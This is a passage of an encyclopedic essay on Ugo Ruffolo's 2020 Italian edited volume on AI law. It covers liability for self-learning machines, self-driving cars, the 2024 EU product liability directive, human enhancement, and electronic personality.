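# Ugo Ruffolo's edited volume "Intelligenza artificiale. Il diritto, i diritti, l'etica" (2020)

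## The book, its contents and the 2017 volume it grew from

*Intelligenza artificiale. Il diritto, i diritti, l'etica* (2020), in English "Artificial intelligence: law, rights, ethics", is a collection of 31 chapters on how Italian and European law deal with AI. Ugo Ruffolo, a civil lawyer at the University of Bologna, edited it for the legal publisher Giuffrè. Much of it concerns self-learning AI, systems whose behaviour changes with training and experience, so that their makers cannot fully foresee it. The European Union had no general statute on AI when the book appeared. The European Parliament had called for civil-law rules on robotics in 2017, and the European Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020, but courts still had to decide cases about injuries caused by robots under rules written for other purposes.

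The book's central question is whether those older rules were good enough. The publisher, now Lefebvre Giuffrè, describes the main subject as a dialectic between demands for new legislation and the capacity of "interpretative evolutions" to give complete legal mediation to "new" phenomena. Legal mediation (*mediazione giuridica*) is Ruffolo's term for how law turns a new phenomenon into rights, duties and remedies, not for settling disputes out of court. Evolutive interpretation means applying an existing rule to facts its drafters did not foresee, without changing its text. For example, a judge could apply an old rule about animals to a robot, without parliament having to pass a robot liability act.

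The publisher's description slightly favours evolutive interpretation, so readers can expect that answer from the editor at least. It puts the word "new" in quotation marks, and it advertises proposals for evolutive interpretation meant to translate "techno-ethical" needs into "techno-law". In the book's vocabulary, techno-ethics covers the ethical demands people make on technology, and techno-law covers the legal rules that give those demands force.

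### Ruffolo and the 2017 volume

Ruffolo came to AI late in a long career. According to his curriculum vitae on the University of Bologna's page *Ugo Ruffolo*, he was born in Soverato, Calabria, in 1942 and started as an assistant at La Sapienza in Rome in 1970. He went on to teach in Calabria, in Perugia, at Luiss, a private university in Rome, and in Bologna, where he held chairs in civil law and communication law. He also runs a law firm with offices in three cities, has sat on company boards, and from 1996 directed a Giuffrè journal on liability, communication and business. Bologna Business School's profile, *Ugo Ruffolo*, describes him as one of the first in Italy to study AI and law, which he now teaches at Bologna as an adjunct professor. Luca Mezzetti, a constitutional lawyer at the same university, called him a founder (*conditor*) of Italian advertising, communication and consumer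 law in his *Introduzione* (2021) to a later Ruffolo volume. Colleagues' introductions tend to be generous, but Mezzetti names the right fields. Consumer law matters here because Italy's Consumer Code contains the rules on product liability, which make producers liable for harm caused by defective products.

Ruffolo's first book on the subject, *Intelligenza artificiale e responsabilità* ("Artificial intelligence and liability", 2017), contains six essays in about 140 pages, with a preface by Giovanni Paciullo. Ruffolo wrote the first three, on the foundations of a law of self-learning robotics, on self-driving and driverless cars, and on liability in medicine and pharmaceuticals. Andrea Amidei, who has remained his co-author, contributed the longest essay, 44 pages on the European legal framework and how it might develop. Maria Costanza wrote on the liability of a business that runs on robots,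 and Francesco Di Giovanni on contracts concluded by intelligent machines.

The headings of the 2017 volume already show the programme of the later book. The first presents a contribution to an organic foundation of AI law as a "manifesto" of *lex robotica*, the law of robots. Giuffrè advertised the 2020 volume in almost the same words, adding only that the time was now ripe. Another heading in the opening essay describes the gaps in the law identified by the European Parliament as "alleged" and states that interpretation can very often produce satisfactory and highly innovative results. The essay on cars treats the self-driving car as a case study in legal mediation and asks whether its liability problems are really so new that existing law cannot manage them. By 2017, then, the editor had already sided with interpreting existing law, though the words "very often" left room for exceptions.

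### The five parts of the 2020 book

The 2020 book is between four and five times as long as the 2017 volume. It has 31 chapters and 31 authors, though several chapters have two authors and a few authors wrote more than one chapter.

| Part | Chapters | First page | Subjects | Some of the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4 | 3 | Ethics | Lorenzo d'Avack, Ugo Pagallo, Paolo Moro, Giovanni Sartor and Francesca Lagioia |
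| II | 7 | 93 | Civil law: liability, rights of the person, privacy, contract | Ruffolo, Amidei, Giusella Finocchiaro, Di Giovanni |
| III | 9 | 277 | Business and labour law, including competition, copyright and patents | Luca Enriques, Marilù Capparelli, Sandro Mainardi, Costanza |
| IV | 7 | 423 | Procedural, criminal, constitutional, administrative, tax and EU law | Roberto Bichi, Beniamino Caravita, Paola Severino, Antonio Uricchio |
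| V | 4 | 593 | AI in particular industries: 5G networks, health care, finance and insurance, advertising | Luca Tomassini, Mario Savini Nicci and Giuseppe Vetrugno |

Civil law has fewer chapters than business law but takes up more pages, over 180. Ruffolo wrote three of its seven chapters alone and a fourth with Amidei, who wrote another alone.

Academics are the largest group of contributors. The back cover of *Intelligenza artificiale* lists fifteen full professors, among them two former university rectors, the president of Italy's National Bioethics Committee, a professor at Oxford and some members of European expert groups on AI. Senior judges also contributed, including the presidents of the Milan court and the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. A third group comes from companies and includes Google's legal director for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the heads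 of the machinery maker IMA and the telecommunications firm Vetrya, and several in-house lawyers. This mix explains the publisher's promise of a dialogue between theory and practice, but it also means that some contributors have a professional stake in the issues they discuss. Capparelli, who was Google's lawyer, writes about the ownership of works made by AI, and Alberto Vacchi, who ran IMA, writes about data and intelligent machines in the factory.

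The book has two prefaces, one by the civil lawyer Guido Alpa and one by Augusto Barbera, then a judge of the Constitutional Court. Alpa writes that manuals on AI and law already existed but that this book is "a true treatise", and he praises its completeness and its plausible solutions to questions nobody had yet tackled. Prefaces usually praise the book, and "treatise" is generous for a collection in which one chapter fills about five pages and another more than forty. His praise for its breadth is better justified, since the book covers almost every branch of Italian law.

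### What the new book added

All four contributors to the 2017 volume returned, and most of their earlier essays have a recognisable successor in the 2020 book. Ruffolo's opening essay became the first chapter on liability. Its title now referred to the foundations of a law of self-learning artificial intelligence rather than "self-learning robotics", as the physical robot was no longer the typical case. In both versions he argues that whoever creates a learning algorithm is directly liable to the people it harms. The essay on cars became a chapter on automated vehicles. Amidei's essay, which had covered both general product liability and sector-by-sector regulation, became two chapters, one on product liability in Part II and one on EU governance in Part IV. Di Giovanni again wrote on the contracts of intelligent machines, now distinguishing the mere automation of smart contracts (agreements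 that software carries out by itself) from the autonomy of machines that learn.

Costanza's subject broadened the most. Her 2017 essay was about the robotised business. Her 2020 chapter, *L'AI: de iure condito e de iure condendo* ("AI: the law as it stands and the law still to be made"), takes up the book's central question and covers AI as an object, the person, contract and civil liability in turn.

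Two short passages in the 2017 volume became full chapters in 2020. The opening essay had ended with a section of at most three pages on liability and the "personification" of AI. Ruffolo expanded this into a chapter of more than twenty pages on electronic personality, the proposal that an AI system might count as a person in law. The medical essay had ended with a few pages on a new dimension of the human body and its inviolability. Ruffolo and Amidei developed these into a chapter of over thirty pages on human enhancement, the use of technology to extend body or mind beyond the treatment of illness. Savini Nicci and Vetrugno took over the subject of medical liability in Part V.

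The rest of the book is new. The 2017 volume had no chapters on ethics, data protection, copyright or competition, or on criminal, constitutional, administrative, tax or labour law. These additions matter because the choice between new rules and evolutive interpretation differs from field to field.

Uricchio, a tax lawyer who also heads ANVUR, the agency that evaluates Italian universities and research, wrote one of the longest chapters, on the taxation of AI "between new taxes and further incentives". It covers proposals for a robot tax, the constitutional limits on such a tax, and the opposite policy of using tax relief to encourage AI. A robot tax could not be introduced through interpretation of existing law alone, because Article 23 of the Italian constitution requires every tax to have a basis in statute. Italy already offered tax incentives. In his preface to another collection of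 the same year, Uricchio, Riccio and Ruffolo's *Intelligenza Artificiale tra etica e diritti* (2020), he mentions the tax credits of the national "Industry 4.0" plan and its special depreciation rules, which let a firm write off more than it had paid for a machine. A robot tax would therefore have fallen on investments that the Italian state was subsidising.

Labour law is closer to the other end. Mainardi's chapter deals mainly with work on digital platforms: which body should regulate it, whether the workers are employees or self-employed, and what powers of direction and surveillance an employer has when software assigns the work. On health and safety, one of his headings describes the existing rules as a system "open to technological evolution", and the next section covers the safety of platform delivery riders. Such a rule can cover a new kind of worker without amendment. It is harder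 to settle whether a rider is an employee in this way, because the older categories can support either answer.

Finocchiaro's chapter covers data protection, where a fairly recent statute was already in force. It sets out the principles of the EU's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation that apply to AI, and gives a separate section to accountability, the duty of whoever processes personal data to be able to show that they comply. Her shorter version, in a volume of lectures that Ruffolo edited in 2021, lists particular points of friction, including the line between personal and anonymous data, data quality, the purpose for which a firm may process data, and the right to an explanation of automated decisions.

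Capparelli wrote two chapters on intellectual property. The first covers the creativity of AI and who holds the rights in a machine-generated work. The second covers inventions and includes a section on recent European Patent Office decisions about inventions made by AI systems. Copyright and patent law both developed around human creators, so they are a hard test of whether existing rules can deal with AI.

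Enriques, the Oxford professor, wrote the shortest of these contributions, on the liability of company directors. Directors normally have to inform themselves before they decide, and Enriques considers whether this might grow into a duty to consult an algorithm. He weighs this against the risk that directors become subservient to the machine, then looks at algorithms as experts on whom a director may rely. The phrase "hindsight 4.0" in his subtitle alludes to the old problem that judges assess a business decision already knowing how it turned out. Courts could create a duty to consult without a statute, by reading it into a director's ordinary duty of care, which makes this a good small example of evolutive interpretation outside accident law.

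Alberto Maria Gambino and Mariachiara Manzi end their chapter on consumers and markets with the central question for competition law, under the heading "antitrust enforcement or new rules?". In a neighbouring chapter on access to data, Mariateresa Maggiolino looks for a role for the existing Consumer Code and antitrust law.

### Later volumes

Ruffolo returned to the subject in a collection he edited with Uricchio and Giuseppe Riccio, which was in print before the end of 2020. Its subtitle describes it as "first reflections" on the Commission's white paper, and the title of his own essay in it names both algorithmic liability and electronic personality. In 2021 he edited *XXVI lezioni di diritto dell'intelligenza artificiale* ("Twenty-six lectures on the law of artificial intelligence"), published by Giappichelli in Turin. Many of the 2020 authors contributed shorter texts to it, arranged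 as lectures, often two to a topic. New or much expanded subjects include credit scoring, pricing algorithms that collude, "mental privacy" and whether a machine can commit a crime. Silvia Guizzardi replaces Capparelli on patents and treats AI first as an inventor's tool and then as an inventor itself.

Mezzetti's introduction to the lectures differs in tone from Giuffrè's description of the 2020 book. For him the fundamental question, though not the only one, is whether AI can surpass human intelligence and become independent of it. He discusses three definitions of the technological singularity, the point at which machines outdo their makers, and summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's catalogue of existential risks. He then turns to the values that engineers ought to build into algorithms, citing the 81-page regulation that the Commission proposed in April 2021.

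The latest successor is *Diritto dell'intelligenza artificiale* ("The law of artificial intelligence"), a two-volume work by Ruffolo and Amidei alone. *Artificial intelligence: navigating the legal and market landscape*, from Luiss, lists it in the Luiss University Press series "Le regole dell'innovazione" ("The rules of innovation"). Severino and Uricchio, who contributed to the 2020 book, were among the speakers when the university presented the work in 2025, according to the event flyer, *Intelligenza artificiale tra diritto e mercato* (2025). The first volume, Ruffolo and Amidei's *Diritto dell'intelligenza artificiale. Vol. 1* (2024), came out in October 2024 with the subtitle "Liability. Contract. Regulation. Autonomous vehicles". It covers civil and criminal liability, electronic personality, algorithmic contracts, and how these interact with data protection law and the EU's new AI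 Act, using autonomous vehicles as its case study. Liability, contract and autonomous vehicles could all have been on the cover in 2017, but by 2024 "regulation" referred to an AI statute already in force.

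## Who pays when a self-learning machine causes harm

Ruffolo answers this question in two chapters of Part II. The first, from page 93, covers liability for self-learning AI in general, and the second, from page 153, applies the same reasoning to automated vehicles. Amidei's chapter on product liability comes between them. Ruffolo restated the whole argument in *Artificial Intelligence e responsabilità* (2022), which cites both chapters. The headings of the 2020 chapters follow largely the same steps, but the details and his replies to critics given below come from the 2022 essay.

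As in 2017, he starts out wary of new statutes. He argues that some apparent gaps in the law exist because the legislature chose not to regulate. An unnecessary new rule can also have unplanned effects elsewhere in the legal system, so he would keep legislation mainly for technical standards. In practice, automated and ordinary cars will share the roads for years, and the old rules will have to govern both. A group of experts advising Italy's Ministry of Economic Development reached a similar view in 2019.

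### Horses, employees and machines

European law has long dealt with harm done by an intelligence that its owner cannot fully control. Roman law had rules on slaves, and the Napoleonic Code had a separate article on animals. In Italy's Civil Code of 1942, Article 2043 sets the general rule that whoever intentionally or negligently causes unjust harm must pay compensation. Later articles do not require the victim to prove fault. They cover the employer of whoever caused the harm (2049), anyone who carries out a dangerous activity (2050), the keeper of a thing (2051), the owner or user of an animal (2052), and the driver and owner of a vehicle (2054).

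Ruffolo also draws on how these rules developed. The Napoleonic Code mentioned harm done by things only in a passing phrase, which French courts stretched to cover industrial machinery and cars. He takes this to show that courts can adapt the law to an industrial revolution by interpreting existing rules. The Italian history supports this claim less well. By his own account, Italian courts were slow to read the same phrase as strict liability, so the drafters of the 1942 code added Articles 2050 and 2054. He relies heavily on both articles, which were new legislation. Product liability, his other main support, came from a 1985 European directive.

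He thinks some of these articles do not fit a learning machine. The rule on employees fails, in his view, because an employer is liable for an employee's wrongful act, and such an act requires a human will. The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner disagrees. He treats autonomous software agents as "digital employees" and looks at how they interact with people, regardless of their internal processes.

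The rule on animals has more Italian support. Ruffolo cites Costanza's chapter in the 2020 book among the works that favour it, and the ministry's experts found the analogy somewhat appealing. Ruffolo objects that an animal's intelligence is limited but general, since it can learn that fire burns and that objects fall, whereas AI is narrow. He also argues that a thing that becomes intelligent is still a thing, so the Code's separate rule for things, Article 2051, should apply.

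The first objection has weakened since 2022, because general-purpose models now handle a wide range of tasks. The second is stronger, but it matters less than one might expect, because both articles make the keeper liable unless he proves a fortuitous event (*caso fortuito*), an outside cause that he could neither foresee nor prevent. The harder question is whether a machine's own deviant learning counts as such an event. If it did, keepers would escape liability in the typical AI case. Ruffolo notices this problem but does not resolve it.

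### Liability from algorithm

Product liability covers the maker of a component as well as the maker of the finished product. Ruffolo's central thesis is that a learning algorithm is a component, because it determines how the product will change after sale. An algorithm taken alone is only a formula or the description of a procedure, and someone who supplies a formula is not normally liable to third parties whom the product injures. Ruffolo argues that the creator of a learning algorithm should be liable directly to injured people, alongside the manufacturer, and not only under contract to the firm that commissioned the work.

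He argues that one defect in such a component would be the absence of built-in limits, which he calls "blocks", to stop the system from learning harmful or unlawful behaviour, including discrimination. He calls a product with these limits an "ethical machine", though he asks only that it obey the law, which is easier to specify than morality. The standard is still demanding, because if a safe design must block every harmful development, almost any harmful act by the machine becomes evidence of a defect. Product liability then comes close to liability for the accident itself.

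The trainer, who trains the system or exposes it to the experience that shapes its behaviour, may also be liable. Ruffolo relies mainly on Article 2051, adding Article 2050 where the activity is dangerous and Article 2043 where the trainer was at fault. Article 2051 is difficult to apply because the trainer may no longer have custody of the machine when it does harm. French lawyers once dealt with a similar problem by distinguishing control of a thing's structure, which its maker could keep, from control of its use. Ruffolo mentions this history without applying it to trainers, but the distinction is the most promising way to solve the custody problem.

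With so many possible defendants, a victim may not know whom to sue. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro (2020), in *Le intelligenze artificiali tra responsabilità civile e sicurezza sociale*, finds the solution in Article 2055, which lets the victim recover the full sum from any one of those responsible for the same harm. Whoever pays can then claim shares from the others. The rule applies even if one defendant is liable for negligence and another without fault. He argues that the rule's main use for AI is to stop the firms involved from all avoiding payment by blaming one another.

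The weak point of Ruffolo's thesis in 2020 was its assumption that software counts as a product, which he acknowledged was open to dispute. One section of Amidei's chapter addresses this question, discussing AI as a "product" and the algorithm as its component. Other sections cover suppliers of training data, the burden of proof, and the prospects for revising the 1985 directive.

### When nobody could have known of the defect

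A producer can escape product liability by proving that technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect when the product went on the market. This "development risk" defence could excuse producers from liability for much of the harm caused by self-learning AI, since they cannot fully foresee what it will do.

Ruffolo uses the defence against the producer. He argues that making a product with an unusually high risk of undiscoverable defects is a dangerous activity, so Article 2050 applies and the producer must pay unless it proves that it took all suitable measures to avoid harm. He has in mind technologies that change faster than their products wear out, so outdated and less safe models stay in use.

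Italian courts have applied Article 2050 to producers of gas cylinders, fireworks, medicines and blood products, reasoning that the danger of the activity passes into the product. They traditionally regarded medicine and carmaking as not dangerous, but came to regard blood transfusions as dangerous during the AIDS epidemic. Ruffolo expects intelligent automation to lead courts to regard robotic surgery and automated diagnosis as dangerous too.

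The argument helps victims less than it first appears to. Ruffolo himself says that judges must assess the producer's safety measures by the knowledge and technology of the time, and against the general danger rather than the particular accident. A producer that did everything the state of the art allowed would therefore escape liability under Article 2050 as well. The article still helps the victim, because the producer has to prove that its measures were suitable and, if it left one out, must pay even for harm that the measure would not have prevented.

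Other Italian scholars are less attached to Article 2050. Ruffolo reports that Procida Mirabelli di Lauro finds it rather disappointing, and he lists an article by Ugo Salanitro as taking the opposite view, without giving its reasons. The outline of Procida Mirabelli di Lauro's own paper has one heading on AI's incompatibility with the development-risk rule and another in favour of absolute liability, backed by insurance, for medical robots and self-driving vehicles. These headings suggest abolishing the development-risk defence, whereas Ruffolo tries to get around it.

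EU law is a bigger obstacle. Since 2002, the Court of Justice has held that member states may not keep a more generous liability regime that rests on the same basis as the product liability directive. Some lawyers conclude that the victim of a defective product cannot also rely on Article 2050. Ruffolo replies that the Court restricts only rival rules on defective products and leaves general grounds of liability alone. In June 2021 the Court again accepted regimes with a different basis, such as fault or a warranty against hidden defects, which he reads as examples only. Article 2050 has a different basis, he says, because it also covers dangerous products that have no defect. He adds that the contrary view would be absurd, because a business could use Article 2050 when a product destroyed its equipment, while a consumer who lost private property in an identical accident could not.

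His reply works for a product that is dangerous without being defective, but it is much weaker for development risk, where the danger is the likelihood of hidden defects. In that case Article 2050 would restore the liability that the directive's defence removes, and the Court might well object.

### A pedestrian outside the crossing

Ruffolo's main example is the self-driving car, which he compares to a horse-drawn cart. The horse followed the road and avoided obstacles while the carter held the reins loosely, and the carter was liable both for his own driving and for what the horse did. Ruffolo regards the century of cars fully controlled by their drivers as a brief interruption in the use of vehicles that partly guide themselves.

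He argues that carmaking might become a dangerous activity because automation makes cars up to 90% safer overall but more dangerous in particular situations, for example to pedestrians outside a crossing. Published analyses by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, support the claim about overall safety, since they found far fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. The claim about particular situations is less certain. Driverless cars have had trouble with unusual situations such as roadworks and emergency scenes, but that does not show that pedestrians outside crossings face a greater risk than before.

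Suppose that such a car, with a driver supervising it, hits a pedestrian outside a crossing. Its learned vision system had a flaw that nobody could have discovered when the car was sold. Under the rules that applied when the book appeared, the pedestrian's claims would look like this:

| Defendant | Rule | What the victim must prove | Defence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | Product liability | Defect, injury and the causal link | Development risk, which succeeds here |
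| Producer | Article 2050, if Ruffolo is right | That production was a dangerous activity and caused the injury | All suitable measures |
| Creator of the algorithm | Product liability for a component | A defect in the algorithm, injury and the causal link | Development risk, or a fault in the carmaker's design or instructions |
| Owner | Article 2054 | That a construction defect caused the injury | Denying the defect or the causal link; development risk does not help |
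| Driver | Article 2054 | That the car's movement caused the injury | Having done everything possible, but this does not excuse construction defects |

Any defendant could also ask for a reduction if the pedestrian was careless.

The fourth paragraph of Article 2054 makes the driver and owner liable for construction defects in any event, so they can be worse off than the company that built the car. Ruffolo's essay describes this rule correctly but cites the second paragraph, which concerns collisions between vehicles. He concludes that people who expect liability to move from drivers to manufacturers are only partly right. He would treat the human in command as the driver even in a car without a steering wheel.

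The pedestrian in this example therefore gets compensation, in practice from the motor insurer. Whether the cost stays with the insurer or passes to the producer depends on how the dispute over Article 2050 is resolved. Leaving it with the insurer is in tension with Ruffolo's own warning that shifting product risks onto owners would discourage them from buying safer cars. A patient injured by a surgical robot cannot rely on Article 2054, so the scope of Article 2050 may matter far more to that patient.

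### Programming the unavoidable collision

Ruffolo rejects some writers' proposals that the law prescribe whom a car should save when it cannot avoid a collision, usually by counting children and expected years of life. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving also rejected this approach, objecting to discrimination by age. Under Article 54 of the Criminal Code, a person in a state of necessity may act to save himself or others. A human driver may therefore make the "selfish" choice and hit careless pedestrians, or the "heroic" one and drive off the road. Since the law does not require drivers to be heroic, he argues, an automatic pilot may not impose heroism on the people inside the car.

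He would go further and treat a car that sacrifices its occupants as a defective product. He points out that a murderer could kill someone in such a car by stepping in front of it beside a ravine, perhaps holding two children, so that the software steers the car over the edge.

Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor, the last two of whom also wrote for the 2020 book, proposed in 2017 to leave the choice to the user through an "ethical knob". The user would set the car in advance to favour the occupants or other people. Ruffolo accepts that this would solve some problems but asks three questions about it:

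- May people decide in advance about rights that the law does not let them give away, as if they were writing a living will?
- What happens to a driver who borrows the car and does not know that its owner chose the heroic setting?
- Does necessity still justify a killing that someone planned beforehand, with no danger present?

On the last point he cites the German Constitutional Court, which in 2006 struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked planes. He suggests that a decision that might be excusable in the moment may be unlawful as a standing rule. This is his most interesting objection, but it also counts against his own position, because a manufacturer that programs every car to protect its occupants has also decided in advance and would need some justification other than necessity.

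### The 2024 Directive and Italian law

The EU has since replaced the 1985 rules with *Direttiva (UE) 2024/2853* (2024), the new product liability directive. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, as Bird & Bird's *La nuova direttiva sulla responsabilità per danno da prodotti difettosi* (2024) explains. The Italian government sent parliament its draft national rules in August 2026, and the Chamber of Deputies published them as *Schema di decreto legislativo recante attuazione della direttiva (UE) 2024/2853* (2026). A committee was still holding hearings on them on 16 September, according to Radio Radicale's *Commissione Giustizia della Camera* (2026).

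The new law confirms most of Ruffolo's thesis on software. Software is expressly a product, and a component may be intangible, so a company that supplies a defective learning system for a car can be liable to the injured pedestrian. The pure inventor is less exposed to liability than Ruffolo wanted, because the Directive's recitals exclude information, including mere source code, and the Italian draft exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

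Under the draft, a court assessing a defect must consider the product's ability to go on learning after sale. A manufacturer that still controls the product, for example because it can send updates, cannot avoid liability by showing that a software defect arose later. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it back on the market counts as a manufacturer. This could include a firm that retrains and resells a system, though not everyone who trains one.

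Italy's draft keeps the development-risk defence, but the producer would have to show that nobody could have discovered the defect either at the time of sale or afterwards, while the product remained under its control. In the pedestrian's case, a flaw that was undiscoverable at sale but came to light a year before the accident would no longer excuse a carmaker that could have sent an update. If the flaw was still undiscoverable on the day of the accident, the producer would still avoid liability, and the victim would again have to rely on Article 2050. The draft preserves claims under other liability regimes, which supports Ruffolo's argument, but an Italian decree cannot overrule the Court of Justice on how far EU law allows such claims.

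The biggest practical change concerns proof. A court can order the producer to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the producer fails to comply. It can also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or the link is likely. Cevolani (2025), in *La nuova disciplina europea della responsabilità per danno da prodotti difettosi*, considers the Directive largely a continuation of the old regime, with digital products and easier proof as the main differences. This fits fairly well with the position of Ruffolo, who had opposed a new liability system for AI but allowed for additions to product liability. Amidei's chapter already had sections on software, training data and proof.

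A second European project, the AI Liability Directive, failed. The Commission proposed it in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier, partly by presuming a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Italy has since addressed the same problem in Legislative Decree 160/2026, which presumes the causal link between a violation and the harm in civil cases, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

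Insurance remains less settled. Ruffolo recommended either compulsory cover that would pay some compensation even when nobody was liable, or a fund that certain producers would contribute to. The draft AI rules that the Italian government approved in June 2026 gave victims a direct claim against the insurer. However, NT+ Diritto's *Danni da intelligenza artificiale* (2026) pointed out that the rules did not oblige anyone to take out a policy. If the defendant is uninsured, the victim has no insurer to claim against.

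## Human enhancement and electronic personality

Liability rules rest on assumptions about who counts as a person and where that person's body ends. Two neighbouring chapters in Part II of the 2020 book cover technologies that make both uncertain. The first, by Ruffolo and Amidei (from p. 179), is about people who use technology to exceed ordinary human abilities. The second, by Ruffolo (from p. 213), is about whether an AI system could become a legal person.

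### A right to enhance oneself

Ruffolo and Amidei had already published an article on "transhumanism" and the rights of the person in the journal *Giurisprudenza italiana* in 2019. Transhumanists want technology to free people from biological limits such as ageing. Ferro (2026) cites the article in *Dal soggetto potenziato al soggetto digitale* when she defines enhancement. Samorè (2023), in *Human enhancement, ovvero una nuova sfida per il diritto*, cites it for the prediction that wearable devices may soon become part of the user's body. Breaking such a device would then legally count as injuring a person, not merely damaging property.

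Article 5 of the Italian Civil Code prohibits people from disposing of their bodies in ways that permanently reduce their physical integrity or are otherwise contrary to law, public order or morality. Suppose a healthy climber asks a surgeon to replace a hand with a stronger artificial one. Article 5 forbids the operation if "integrity" means the natural body, but the operation may be lawful if it means what the body can do, since the climber would lose nothing. The drafters of 1942 can hardly have had the second reading in mind, so a court would have to reach it by evolutive interpretation.

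The Constitution offers more support. Article 2 protects inviolable rights, Article 13 personal liberty, and Article 32 health, including the freedom to refuse treatment. Ruffolo and Amidei read Article 5 together with these three provisions under a heading on self-determination and the "right to enhance oneself", which none of the provisions mentions. Samorè relies on the same three articles because she thinks people define health for themselves. However, she also finds limits to enhancement in Articles 13 and 32, together with Article 3 on equality. Citing these articles will not decide a case if they can both support and restrict enhancement.

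Miglino, Ricci and Ricci (2025), in *Human enhancement e principi di libertà, uguaglianza, solidarietà e dignità*, make a stronger argument for the right, although they later restrict it. In a liberal legal system people may do whatever the law does not forbid, and the EU's AI Act does not forbid enhancement. The constitution of the World Health Organization, which Italy adopted in 1947, defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being. If Article 32 protects health in that sense, it also protects people who want to be better than normal. But Article 32 also guarantees free care to the poor, so on this definition someone who could not afford a memory implant could ask the state to pay for it.

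Ruffolo and Amidei distinguish "curative" enhancement from enhancement that improves. As Samorè explains, the means are often identical and only the aim differs. Therapy restores normal functioning in a sick body, whereas enhancement takes a healthy one beyond it. Doctors use brain stimulation on patients with neurological disorders, for example, and researchers have tried it on healthy people to improve their mental performance. But "normal" is an unreliable standard. A vaccine gives a healthy body resistance it lacked, and few people would want to prohibit vaccines for that reason. The distinction can help a health service decide what to pay for, but it is a poor guide to what the law should ban.

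Palmerini, in *Human enhancement between ideology and market*, takes a more practical approach and treats enhancement as a market. Companies sell substances and devices that they claim improve physical or mental performance, and the rules on product safety and fair trading that apply to them are still incomplete. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, for instance, also covers brain-stimulation equipment with no medical purpose. Someone burned by such equipment can rely on these rules whether or not there is a constitutional right to use it.

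### Soldiers, descendants and equal access

Two of the chapter's fourteen sections are about military enhancement, and Ruffolo and Amidei used it again in a 2021 lecture to illustrate the whole subject. Soldiers are a good test case because the argument for enhancement rests on free choice, and soldiers are under orders. Under Article 32, the state can impose medical treatment only by statute and within the limits set by respect for the human person, so a commander's order alone could not justify an implant.

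A soldier who agrees to enhancement is a harder case. Ruffolo and Amidei put the word "accepted" in quotation marks and consider such agreements under Article 5. A soldier whose posting depends on agreeing is less free than a private customer. Article 5 seems outdated when it stops the climber from choosing an artificial hand, but here its limits on what anyone can validly agree to could protect even a soldier who has signed a consent form.

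Genetic changes can pass to descendants, who have no say in them. Ruffolo and Amidei discuss this as a matter of protecting the "human condition", and then turn to enforcement. A court can punish a clinic but cannot reverse the change in a child already born. Italy's Law 40 of 2004 on assisted reproduction already explicitly prohibited altering the genes of embryos, eggs or sperm except for diagnosis or therapy.

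In 2022 parliament also added the protection of biodiversity to Article 9 of the Constitution, partly in the interest of future generations. Ferro makes bold use of this environmental clause to assess genetic enhancement, treating the human species as something the law protects.

On equality, Ruffolo and Amidei ask whether there is a right of "equal access" to enhancement. Miglino and colleagues consider several principles that might restrict the wealthy:

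- **Balance between rights.** In a 2013 case about a polluting steelworks, the Constitutional Court held that no fundamental right may become a "tyrant" over the others. The right to health therefore has limits, but the ruling does not say where they lie in this case.
- **Solidarity.** Following the philosopher John Rawls, the state might require enhanced people to use their abilities for others. The three authors doubt that people who had paid for their superiority would do so willingly.
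- **Equality before the law.** A ban on discrimination does not stop people from spending their own money on their bodies.
- **Equal opportunity.** This could justify subsidies for people who cannot afford enhancement, but not a prohibition for those who can.

They find their answer in the original purpose of equality, which was to abolish castes, and in the "equal social dignity" that Article 3 guarantees. They conclude that no wealthy person should be allowed an enhancement that others cannot have, though they accept that much of the problem would disappear if everyone could afford the technology. The argument is persuasive against a hereditary biological elite but weaker against an expensive memory implant, because Italians may already buy their children private schooling and other lasting advantages.

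Enhancement also complicates compensation. Suppose an implant gives someone exceptionally sharp sight and an accident reduces it to the ordinary level. If a court measures the loss against a normal healthy person, the victim has lost nothing. Ferro proposes applying by analogy the rules on "differential damage", which Italian courts use when an accident worsens an existing disability. The court would compare the victim's condition before and after the accident. This is a modest and convincing extension of existing law, and it doesn't require courts to decide what a normal human being is.

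### Reading the mind

The chapter then moves from the body to the mind, with brain-computer interfaces that connect the nervous system to an external device. Researchers have tested them on patients left unable to communicate by strokes, accidents or degenerative diseases. Samorè describes early attempts at "mind reading" with algorithms that anticipate speech.

Ruffolo and Amidei treat this as a threat to a person's most intimate sphere. Data protection law already covers part of the problem, since recordings of an identifiable person's brain activity are personal data. In a 2021 lecture on "mental privacy", Amidei treated neural data as personal data but ended with a section on individual autonomy, "beyond privacy". That section matters because a device that stimulates the brain might influence a decision as well as reveal one.

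Contract law lets people escape agreements they made because of mistake, threats or fraud. Ferro considers these grounds inadequate for interference with the brain and sees an urgent need for "neurorights". EU governments have not yet gone that far. In the León Declaration of October 2023, they committed to human-centred neurotechnology that respects rights, but people cannot enforce the declaration in court.

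The chapter's last section is about mind uploading, the idea of copying a mind onto a computer. Ruffolo and Amidei place it partly under *fanta-diritto*, "science-fiction law", but it leads to the next chapter's subject, whether something that runs on a computer could be a person.

### Making the machine pay

The European Parliament had taken up that question in its resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil-law rules for robotics. Fanetti (2022), in *Intelligenza artificiale, personalità e responsabilità extracontrattuale*, quotes the resolution's main premise that the more autonomous robots are, the less they can count as mere tools in other people's hands. Parliament asked the Commission to consider several solutions, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a special legal status under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be "electronic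 persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused.

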